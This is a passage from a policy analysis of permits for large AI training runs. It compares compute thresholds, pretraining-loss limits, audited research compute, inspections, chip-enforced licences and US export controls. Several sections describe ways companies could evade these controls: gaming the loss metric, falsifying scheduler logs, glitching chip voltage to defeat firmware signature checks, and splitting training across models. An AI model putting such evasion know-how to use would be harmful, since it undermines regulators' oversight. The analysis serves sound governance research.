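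The fastest rate probably exaggerates how easily small developers could catch up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little or not at all in small runs and become more valuable as runs grow. In Davidson's invented example, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. An estimate from frontier runs may therefore not apply to a cluster of nine chips. It would apply much better to a drop from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, which is the range that matters most for a permit rule.

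Progress can also change speed abruptly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same set of the company's own code. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Radar Digital notes that scores on tests of what the models could do did not start improving faster to the same extent, and researchers disagree about why. A regulator that had used the earlier trend to set its threshold in January 2026 would have had reason to review it by summer.

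### Gains from outside the counted run

A developer can also improve a model in ways that a limit on one run's training compute covers poorly or not at all. One is *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model a little more. If another company spent 10^26 operations training that model and then published it, the developer benefits from that training but may need to order very little compute itself. To address this, the draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a separate fine-tuning ceiling of 10^23 operations, a tenth of its ceiling for training from scratch. About 33 H100s could reach the fine-tuning ceiling in 90 days. A cloud company would have to check many customers at that level and would still need to know which model each one had started from.

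*Distillation* trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The larger model may have been trained years earlier or at another company, so counting only the new run understates the compute behind the smaller model. Counting the compute used to generate the answers, as the European Commission does, helps only if the developer reports it.

*Reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining. For example, according to Kaplan's figures, as reported by Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5.

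A permit's ceiling can and should include reinforcement learning, but this work is hard to recognise. For much of this stage, the model produces answers for a program to grade, and a data centre may do this in the same way as it answers users' questions. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for auditing how AI companies use their chips, classifies these practice attempts as internal inference, meaning the use of a finished or partly finished model inside the company. A provider that looked only for signs of ordinary training might therefore miss them.

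*Inference* means running a model after training. Many models give better answers when they can reason for longer, so a developer can get more from a model without training it further. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that AI laws assume models become more capable through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to methods such as longer reasoning. Caputo also saw growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits, a view that OpenAI's 2026 results make hard to maintain. But the warning still holds, because the laws would miss gains from longer reasoning whether or not pretraining stalled.

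Barnett raises the possibility that governments would have to monitor inference if longer reasoning could make a model dangerous. Monitoring might be manageable if such reasoning took so many chips that only large, monitored clusters could do it. Otherwise it would be very hard, because a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training can run on a few.

### Lowering the threshold over time

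The simplest response to algorithmic progress is to lower the threshold. A provider would check the same billing records as before against the new number, and could apply the rule before releasing any chips. Anthropic already recommends 10^25 operations for AI safety rules.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations could raise costs for smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his point that the figure is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Kaplan's disclosure four days later makes that gap look narrower. A developer that reaches 10^25 operations spends around $21 million on chips alone, so it is small only compared with the market leaders. Sacks's concern applies more strongly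 to later reductions in the threshold. At 10^24 operations the chips cost about $2 million, and a permit might take a considerable share of a start-up's time and money.

Governments also cannot keep lowering the threshold forever. Barnett expects compute-based rules to become infeasible if progress continues unchecked, for example if a single consumer graphics chip could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett's scheme would therefore restrict some AI research as well as training, which goes far beyond a permit for large runs.

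### Tests of what a model can do

A government worried about dangerous abilities could make those abilities the trigger for requiring a permit, as the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill partly does. But the model doesn't exist yet when the provider releases the chips, and the provider's meters would not show later test results.

The issuer could instead set a developer's threshold using tests of its previous model. If that model had shown a worrying ability in cyberattacks, the issuer could mark the developer in its register as needing a permit for every run above 10^24 operations, while other developers would need one only above 10^25. The provider would look up the customer and apply the threshold listed there. This would work fairly well for companies that build one model after another, but the issuer would have no earlier results for a new company or for one that concealed them.

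### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another measure, pretraining loss, in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. To calculate it, the developer runs the model on some text and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss, also called *log-perplexity*, is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so a better predictor has a lower loss.

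*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. In natural logarithms, the model would then give the right continuation a probability of about 50%, on a geometric average. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based partly on this measure and wait at each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to continue.

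Unlike training compute, loss accounts for better algorithms. If a new method lets a developer make a stronger base model with a third of the compute, its loss still falls. But loss has serious problems as a basis for permits. By 凤凰网's account, Kaplan says that developers could easily make the figure worse without weakening the model. A loss limit would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although 凤凰网 gives GPT-4.5 a lower capability score (137) than o3 (149). Kaplan also fears that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of teaching a model unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

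Davidmanheim adds that the figures from different companies are not directly comparable. Loss is an average over pieces of text, and Anthropic divides each word into more pieces than OpenAI does. If two models each have a total loss of 1.4 on a word, but one company divides the word into two pieces and the other into four, the average loss is 0.7 for the first and 0.35 for the second. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

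They are more worried that companies will game the measure. A model that could never write the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but might otherwise be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they would need to read training code and data to catch subtler ones. A company might also have a legitimate reason to train its model to predict text differently, which would make it unclear whether the company was gaming the measure.

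Larsen and colleagues also expect a loss limit to create a backlog of better algorithms that companies have discovered but cannot yet use in full. A thief, or a company that left the agreement, could use them all at once. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because delay has value even if some of the progress later happens quickly. A compute threshold lets developers use each improvement immediately, so it creates less of this backlog but also slows them down less.

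A model's loss is of little use to a compute provider, because the provider cannot know it before the customer trains the model. The developer could forecast the loss in its permit application, and the permit could require a pause when the model reached a certain loss, just as it could require a pause for capability tests.

### A developer's total research compute

A rule could also count all the compute a company uses to make its models more capable, rather than counting each run separately. Under a scheme Dean and Larsen describe, the company would log all the compute it used, with the user, chip type, time and purpose. It would then separate work on capabilities, including experiments, data generation and training, from safety research, serving customers and idle time. Every two weeks or so, it would publish the share of compute in each category, and an outside auditor would verify the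 figures.

They designed this to slow AI development by moving chips from capabilities research to other work, not to trigger permits. In their examples, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. A permit issuer could use the same measure, requiring approval before a developer used more than a stated amount of compute on capabilities research in a year, however many runs that involved. Developers could not then avoid the requirement by splitting the work into smaller runs, and reinforcement learning and distillation would count toward the total.

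A provider could not apply such a rule by itself. Suppose it rented 100,000 H100s to one developer for a year. At 40% of peak speed, the chips would perform about 1.25 × 10^27 operations. Capabilities research would use 8.2 × 10^26 of these if its share were 66% and 2.5 × 10^26 if its share were 20%, but the bill would be the same. Before releasing the chips, the provider could tell the issuer only the maximum this order could add to the developer's total.

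Enforcement would therefore depend mostly on the auditor. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method could not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For the developer with 100,000 chips, 6% of its compute would be 7.5 × 10^25 operations. That error may be acceptable if the aim is to slow the whole industry, but it is enough for a training run well above 10^25. The line between capabilities and safety research is also blurred, and the proposal counts work that serves both purposes as capabilities research.

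Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute and a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. A permit issuer could build on these arrangements, which are voluntary for now.

| Trigger | What a provider knows before releasing chips | What it needs from someone else |
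|---|---|---|
| Fixed or falling compute threshold | The likely total for its own order | The customer's orders from other providers |
| Rate of compute | The peak speed of the chips | Whether they will train a model |
| Capability tests | Nothing | Results from the developer's earlier models |
| Pretraining loss | Nothing | A forecast, then measurements during the run |
| Total research compute | The most that its order could add | An audited division of the developer's compute |

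### Compute as a first filter

The argument for keeping compute in the rule is based on the middle column of this table. A provider can estimate the size of an order from its own records before training starts. For the other measures of a model's strength, it would have to rely on what the developer or the issuer reported.

A compute threshold can determine which customers have to apply, and the issuer can then use better evidence to judge how dangerous each run is. If a company whose last model was unremarkable orders 10^25 operations to train a weather model, the issuer could approve the application in a day. An order of the same size from a developer whose last model was close to a dangerous capability would deserve a full review. Forecasts of pretraining loss, earlier test results and the developer's total research compute would be useful at this stage, when the issuer has the legal power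 to demand them.

Governments also have a good reason to act before training, because finished models would be much harder to control. Barnett points out that nobody can reliably verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. A permit check that lets through some small runs may therefore still be worth having if it stops a few large ones.

A fixed threshold works only for a limited time. In the LessWrong thread, backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may already have enough compute to train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which nobody has established. But one can calculate how long a lower threshold would last. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with less than a threshold of 10^25 in about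 two years. If it falls 60-fold a year, that will take less than seven months. A legislature would struggle to amend a statute that quickly, so the law would have to let the regulator lower the threshold itself.

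## Who checks the permit when the developer owns the data centre?

Several of the largest developers depend on *self-supplied compute*, which is compute from data centres that a developer owns or controls. When a developer trains on it, there is no outside provider to check the permit, however low the threshold is.

The check in the 50,000-chip example works because the cloud company and the developer want different things. The cloud company wants to earn its $432 million, but it has no share in the model and could lose a lot by breaking the law. It also keeps billing records that the developer cannot alter. A company that owns both the chips and the model places no order and pays no bill. Its infrastructure team would have to ask its research team for the token, and both teams answer to a chief executive who wants the model finished. The company also runs the meters, so it could falsify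 the count of operations.

### How much frontier compute is self-supplied

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Much of that compute serves outside customers or ordinary products, so these shares are weak evidence of who trains frontier models on their own chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives rough estimates for the five developers with the most compute.

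| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | Probably 1 million or more | Rented from Google and Amazon |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly its own Colossus data centres |
| Google DeepMind | Probably under half of Google's 4 million working chips | Google |
| Meta's AI lab | Probably less than OpenAI | Mostly Meta, with some rented |

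By these estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute, the labs inside Google and Meta used about 15%, and xAI used roughly 4%. Together, the five developers therefore supplied about half of their own compute. The figures for Google and Meta are the weakest, because Epoch AI had to guess how much of each company's fleet goes to frontier AI and how much to other work, such as choosing what people see on Instagram.

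Since then, xAI, now part of SpaceX, has rented out all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic. This makes SpaceX an outside provider at Colossus 1, though it still supplies its own compute at another site.

Other deals make it harder to tell who the provider is. Anthropic has begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute from them. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. OpenAI has leased a 10-gigawatt campus, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. The campus has more than five times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Under some leases the landlord supplies only a building and electricity, and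 the tenant brings the chips. Regardless of the contract's terminology, a permit law should therefore put the duty on whoever controls access to the chips.

### Suppliers that own part of their customer

Even developers that rent compute often rent it from their own investors. Forlini, citing Anthropic's stock market prospectus, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each a supplier, investor, competitor and customer of Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors' financial newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Microsoft is both OpenAI's largest supplier and an investor in it.

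A supplier that invests in a developer may gain far more from a successful model than from renting out the chips. According to the newsletter, Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mainly from its stock in Anthropic. If an unlawful run raised the value of the stake by even 5% of that gain, the supplier would make $615 million, nearly five times the $130 million profit assumed earlier for the example order.

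The contracts also give suppliers a reason to keep delivering. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as the suppliers deliver it, so a supplier that withheld chips for lack of a permit would delay its own income.

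With contracts this large, a developer may receive chips long before it decides which of them will train which model. Anthropic's own software distributes its work among different providers' chips. A check at delivery would therefore come too early, and a provider would have to look for a token whenever a large training job began.

A supplier that competes with its customer creates the opposite danger, because it could use a permit check as an excuse for delay. It would also learn the size and dates of the customer's next run from the token. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers might put their own needs first and learn about its plans. Each supplier should therefore see only the limits for its own share of the run.

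### Treating a company as its own provider

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute providers" rather than cloud companies partly to include firms like Meta, which mostly supply their own compute. They write that an AI company should not escape the rules by classing its use as internal or by failing to name itself as a customer.

Under a permit law, the company's data-centre division would need a token before giving its own researchers enough chips for a run above the threshold. The company could build this check into its scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. But it would still be certifying its own compliance, so Heim and colleagues want governments to regulate the providers too. Providers would report their large clusters, as Executive Order 14110 required, and officials would make spot checks. A register of chip sales and transfers would help officials find clusters that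 companies had not reported. Governments might also license providers, as some license water companies, and could make the licence or access to the newest chips depend on compliance.

Heim and colleagues also warn that linked developers and providers have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress in AI. They suggest more outside scrutiny of these firms, a whistleblower scheme, and eventually rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Antitrust law could limit the closest partnerships.

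These remedies work better when the developer and the compute provider are separate companies. A government could cap Amazon's stake in Anthropic, but it could not make Google independent of Google DeepMind without breaking up the company. Losing access to the newest chips is also a weaker threat to a company that designs its own. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from its own TPU chips, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Google still relies on outside factories to make them.

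Fines would have to be much larger for a developer that owns its data centre than for a cloud company, because the developer would earn money from the model itself, not just from renting out computers. If a developer expected an unpermitted model to earn it $5 billion and inspectors caught one such run in four, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion to deter it. Few legislatures would set a fine that high. Suspending the developer's licence to operate data centres, or forbidding it to use the model, would probably be a stronger deterrent.

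### What inspectors could find

Inspections could begin without new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI chips and lists physical inspection among those governments could use now. However, inspections take a lot of labour and do not allow continuous monitoring. The strictest audits researchers have proposed are not yet feasible. They would use short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware to catch deliberate deception.

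A large developer could finish a run between inspections. At 40% efficiency, the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s could in principle perform the example's 2.05 × 10^26 operations in three and a half days. An inspector who came once a month would need records of what the chips had done since the last visit, and a way to know that the company had not edited them. The scheduler could send the issuer a signed copy of its log every day, which would prevent the company from rewriting the log later but not from entering false descriptions at the time.

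Outsiders hold some evidence the company cannot change. The chip seller knows how many chips it delivered, and the electricity company knows how much power the site draws. The example run would need about 56 megawatts at the average for OpenAI's data centres, which is a little over a kilowatt per H100-equivalent. These records would expose an undeclared data centre but not an undeclared run at a known site, because, as Ansari notes, a power reading alone cannot distinguish training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. No published study has measured how many false alarms such checks would raise.

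Insiders may be the best protection against a false log. A frontier run involves many engineers, and any of them could report a false log if the law barred the company from firing them for it and let them give the issuer confidential records. They would need to know that the permit was missing, so the law could also require the company to show everyone working on the run the token's serial number, which they could look up in the issuer's register.

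### Chips that stop without a licence

Another approach is to build the check into the chip, so that the chip won't work without the government's approval, whoever owns it. The simplest version is *offline licensing*. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) describes a licence as a small signed file that identifies one chip, lets it run for a set number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's calculations) and has its own licence number. The owner can load the file onto the chip without an internet connection.

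When the chip starts up, its built-in software, or *firmware*, checks the regulator's signature on the licence, the chip's identity and whether the licence number is higher than any the chip has already used. It then records the number and counts down the allowance as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until the owner loads another licence. The regulator can shut down a developer by no longer issuing it licences.

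Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 running at about 1.8 billion cycles a second would use it up in just over six days, so the 50,000-chip run would need about 19 licences per chip, or 950,000 in all. Computers could issue these automatically, but each chip must also record which licences it has used. Petrie suggests using one-time fuses for this, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days. A developer that had just loaded new licences when the issuer revoked its permit could perform another 3 × 10^25 operations before the chips stopped.

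A more serious weakness is that clock cycles measure how long a chip runs, not what it does. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and because the aim was only to switch chips on or off. But a company with 1.7 million H100s needs licences for all of them just to serve its users. Six days' allowance for that fleet would cover a run of more than 3 × 10^26 operations. The regulator could prevent the run only by withholding licences the company also needs for its other work.

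### A hardware licence for one training run

Petrie and colleagues propose *operating licences* that could apply to a single training run. In their Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a security processor that can read the data going in and out. The processor would attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result the chip passed on, recording the operations that produced it. Other processors would add up these receipts to work out the total compute used to train a model, even one trained on 50,000 chips.

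The processors could then block any step that took a run past 10^26 operations unless an authority had signed a licence for that particular run. This is very close to a run permit, except that the hardware checks it instead of the provider. The licence would have to expire unless renewed, because an owner could block a message ordering its chips to stop but could not forge a renewal.

A developer could still train several specialised models separately and combine them afterwards. Petrie and colleagues say the processors could not easily detect that each model was part of a larger system. They expect separate training to restrict how intelligent the combined system could be, and suggest setting the limits lower to allow for this workaround. A regulator could also ask developers what each model was for and look for many similar runs happening at the same time.

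### What exists now, and what needs new chips

Some of the technology needed to license chips already exists. Petrie (2024) inferred from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 already accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer and blocks a return to older versions. Petrie estimated that a robust licensing update would take about six months to develop. Two years later, Ansari still classed on-chip metering and off-switches as needing research and noted that no working prototypes existed. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose including offline licensing in a global system for pausing AI, but they also acknowledge that not all of the hardware mechanisms are ready.

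Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare four ways of adding such controls.

| Method | Could it reach installed chips? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the computers that manage the chips | Yes | Easiest for the owner to change |
| Firmware update | Yes, with the manufacturer's help | Physical attacks on the chip |
| Added or replaced component | Yes | Easier to detach than a built-in one |
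| Circuits built into the chip | No | Takes years |

A firmware update could reach chips that companies have already bought. Petrie suggests that a government order owners to install the update or make installation a condition of buying more chips. Each chip could then produce a signed report showing that it no longer accepts the old version. An owner determined to cheat might replace the firmware and disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature, which can make the check pass. Doing this reliably on thousands of chips would be difficult, but a data-centre owner has all its chips in one place and plenty of time.

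In all of these designs, the manufacturer's signature protects the licence only if the manufacturer is honest and independent of the chips' owner. Nvidia signs the firmware for chips that SpaceX owns, but Google controls the design of the TPUs on which it trains its own models. If Google also signed their firmware, it could sign a version without the licence check. To prevent this, the regulator would need to approve each version and test chips from the data centre, so it would still need the inspectors that the hardware was supposed to replace.

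In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes a stronger design that fixes the regulator's public key in the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks would each control an essential function, such as addition, and stop it when the block's allowance ran out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy about 0.5% of a chip like the H100. Auditors could take apart a sample of finished chips, including Google's TPUs, to look for secret changes.

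Building controls into the chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate 1 to 4 years to add them to all the leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful at the frontier. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between late 2030 and late 2034.

Even that may be optimistic for a permit rule, because chips that are too old to be competitive can still do training that requires a permit. At a threshold of 10^25 operations, 3,250 old H100s would be enough to reach it in a 90-day run. Installed chips would therefore need registration and inspection for as long as they worked. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), authorities would probably have to track even the new chips to some degree.

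### The danger of a remote off-switch

A government that can withhold licences can switch off any chip that needs them. At $3 per chip-hour, shutting down the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s would idle about $122 million worth of compute a day and cut off everyone who used the models running on them. A government could also use this power to punish a company for its politics or put pressure on another country. Ansari considers the political objection to remote disablement more serious than the technical ones, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system of this kind would have significant potential for abuse.

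If someone destroyed every copy of the regulator's private key, Petrie's embedded blocks would disable the chips permanently. If someone stole the key, they could issue unlimited licences. Petrie proposes secure backups, different keys for different batches of chips, and licences that last for days so that a brief network failure would not stop a data centre. Longer licences protect better against accidents, but they also let a developer keep using its chips for longer after a revocation.

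Much of the danger comes from requiring a licence for ordinary use. Petrie and colleagues suggest *baseline rules*, which would let chips keep doing small or pre-approved work after a licence expired. A developer whose training permit lapsed could still serve its finished models. But these rules would have to be right from the start, because regulators could not reliably make owners install a correction.

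### Three ways to check

*Inspected self-certification* in this table means that the company checks its own permits and reports its own compute, and officials audit it.

| | Provider check | Inspected self-certification | Chip-enforced licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Rented compute | Company-owned data centres that officials know about | Any chip with the mechanism, wherever it is |
| Readiness | Could start with existing billing and access controls | Could start now, but reliable logs need work | Firmware needs development; new chips need years |
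| Resistance to a dishonest owner | Good if the provider is independent, weaker if it is an investor | Depends on records, surprise visits and insiders | Potentially high, but lower if the owner designs the chip |
| Risk of abuse | A provider may obstruct a rival | Officials see trade secrets | Whoever holds the keys could stop many chips at once |

For the next few years, a permit law would have to rely on companies like Google, Meta and SpaceX to certify their own compliance, subject to inspection. It would also need those inspections wherever a supplier has a large stake in its customer. The main thing missing is a record of use that the owner cannot alter. The security processor that Petrie and colleagues describe could provide one by counting operations and signing the totals, without any power to stop the chip.

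Such a meter would also be easier to protect. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) points out that where inspectors can visit occasionally, it may be enough that tampering leaves visible traces. The issuer can send inspectors to a data centre in its own country, and can order the company to stop a run if the meter shows more operations than the permit allows. A hardware off-switch would help most where inspectors cannot go or the owner would defy the order.

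## What happens to compute outside the issuing country?

A government can send inspectors only to data centres in its own country, and it can easily punish only companies that have operations or assets there. But a developer can train a model wherever there are enough chips and electricity. The reach of a permit law therefore depends on where the developer is based, where the data centre is, who runs it and whose technology is in the chips.

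### Four ways a training run can cross a border

Suppose the United States requires run permits and no other country does. The developer in the example still wants 50,000 H100s for 120 days.

| Case | Example | Whose law reaches the provider | What the American rule could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic developer renting abroad | A Californian developer rents from a Norwegian company in Norway | Norway's | Punish the developer for training without a permit |
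| Foreign developer renting at home | A French developer rents from an American company in Texas | America's | Make the provider refuse the order |
| Domestic provider's data centre abroad | A Malaysian developer rents from an American company in Malaysia | Both countries' | Make the American company check permits there too, unless Malaysian law forbids it |
| Foreign developer on foreign chips | A Chinese developer trains on Huawei chips in China | China's | Nothing, without China's agreement |

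The rule works best when a foreign developer rents compute inside the issuing country, such as a French company using a data center in Texas. The provider would have to check the company's permit before supplying the compute, whereas the 2024 cloud-customer rule would only have required it to verify the customer's identity and report the training run. Reviewing the permit application would be harder, and the issuer would need the French government's help, because it could not make a surprise visit to the company's Paris office or protect French engineers who reported a false application.

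Congress could make it an offence for an American company to train above the threshold anywhere in the world without a permit, as American law already forbids companies to bribe foreign officials. A Norwegian provider could verify a permit token but would have no duty to ask for one, so a Californian developer using that provider would in effect be certifying its own compliance. The developer might also have a Norwegian subsidiary place the order, so the law should apply to any company whose ultimate parent is American.

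An American company with a data centre in Malaysia has to obey both governments. Malaysia might forbid it to give customer records to a foreign regulator, or object to American officials deciding which Malaysian companies may train a model. Still, an American permit requirement could cover most of the world's AI compute, because five American companies own most of it, including data centres in other countries.

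A common case, intermediate between the Malaysian and Chinese examples, is a foreign company running Nvidia chips in its own data centre outside the United States. The United States claims authority over those chips through its export controls, and has used that claim to regulate what foreign cloud companies do with them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the most ambitious of these controls, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on where the recipient and its ultimate parent were based. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a guide to the rule by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes three tiers.

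| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most other countries, including Singapore, Israel and some members of NATO and the EU | Up to a quota |
| 3 | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | Licences normally refused |

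The quotas were set in *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Each Tier 2 country could normally get licences for 790 million TPP over the three years from 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. The example order would have used up a country's entire allowance. A Tier 2 company could also import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, equal to about 1,700 H100s. At 40% efficiency, 1,700 H100s would take almost six months to perform 10^25 operations.

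Companies could exceed the quotas by getting their data centres approved in advance. A company based in Tier 1 could then build in Tier 2 countries, but it had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in Tier 1 and could put no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep half of their AI compute in the United States. Companies based in Tier 2 could get larger allowances, which the government set at about the cluster size of the previous generation of frontier models, roughly 12 months behind the frontier.

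These limits would have kept most frontier compute in allied countries, but companies could still have carried out training runs above today's thresholds elsewhere. A company that owned the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s could have put 119,000 in one Tier 2 country, enough to perform 10^26 operations in 25 days. Unlike a run permit, a quota also does not restrict what the owner trains once the chips arrive.

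The rule also required exporters to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. It exempted models with published weights, and any closed model weaker than the strongest published one. A run permit would cover both open and closed models, because it applies before anyone knows whether the developer will publish the weights.

The regulation connected this control to the supply of compute by warning cloud companies. According to AGORA's database copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a cloud company that helped a customer based outside Tier 1 train such a model ran a substantial risk of aiding and abetting a violation if the customer then exported the weights without a licence. The company was therefore supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

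Suppose a Brazilian developer had ordered the 50,000 chips in Texas. The run would have exceeded 10^26 operations, so the provider should have asked where the model would be kept. If the developer had answered that it would stay on American servers, training could have begun without any approval.

A less prominent clause came much closer to a permit check. To receive chips without a licence, companies in Tier 1 countries had to sign a certificate promising not to rent them to customers based outside Tier 1 for training a model covered by the rule, unless the US government had authorised it first. A German cloud company would thus have had to turn the Brazilian developer away until Washington approved. No other American rule has combined a compute threshold, government approval before training and a provider that had to refuse unapproved customers. But the requirement applied only to customers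 based outside Tier 1, so a German or American developer could have trained the same model on the same chips without approval.

Gibson Dunn doubted that the government could enforce the rule. The United States claimed authority over closed models trained anywhere with controlled chips, but it was unclear how foreign developers would learn of the claim or whether they would accept it. Most of the requirements were due to begin on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so these questions were never answered. The formal rescission came a year and a half later, in a new rule about renting chips.

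### What governs rented chips now

Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy because US regulators did not treat providing computing capacity as an export. This gap prompted Egan and Heim's proposal. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security adopted that interpretation in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

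The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will supply a large amount of compute to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. If the data centre takes on such customers after the sale, its owner or operator needs a licence.

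Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. At 40% efficiency, those chips would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, so the control begins far below any likely permit threshold. The limit applies to the chips' combined speed, so it covers serving models as well as training them. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it less useful to split an order among one operator's sites. A customer could still try splitting it among several unconnected operators.

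Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat works mainly against operators that want to buy more American chips. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, so a data centre may have to work out whether a customer is really running one.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American developer that files these reports can therefore still build a large data centre in Malaysia and train any model there.

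A foreign company that rents chips inside the United States is less affected, because the new restrictions apply to shipments to overseas data centres and renting still does not appear to count as an export. A Chinese company renting chips in Texas may therefore fall outside the rule, although its provider would be easier to regulate under an American permit law than a provider overseas.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau authority over foreigners' use of controlled chips through the cloud. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that two Republicans and two Democrats sponsor the Senate version, but the Senate has not passed it. A milder bill, introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily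 report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). Lawmakers are also trying to add export controls to the annual defence bill, according to Wen's *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (2026). Even if all these measures passed, an American developer would not need approval for a training run at home or abroad.

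### Would developers move abroad?

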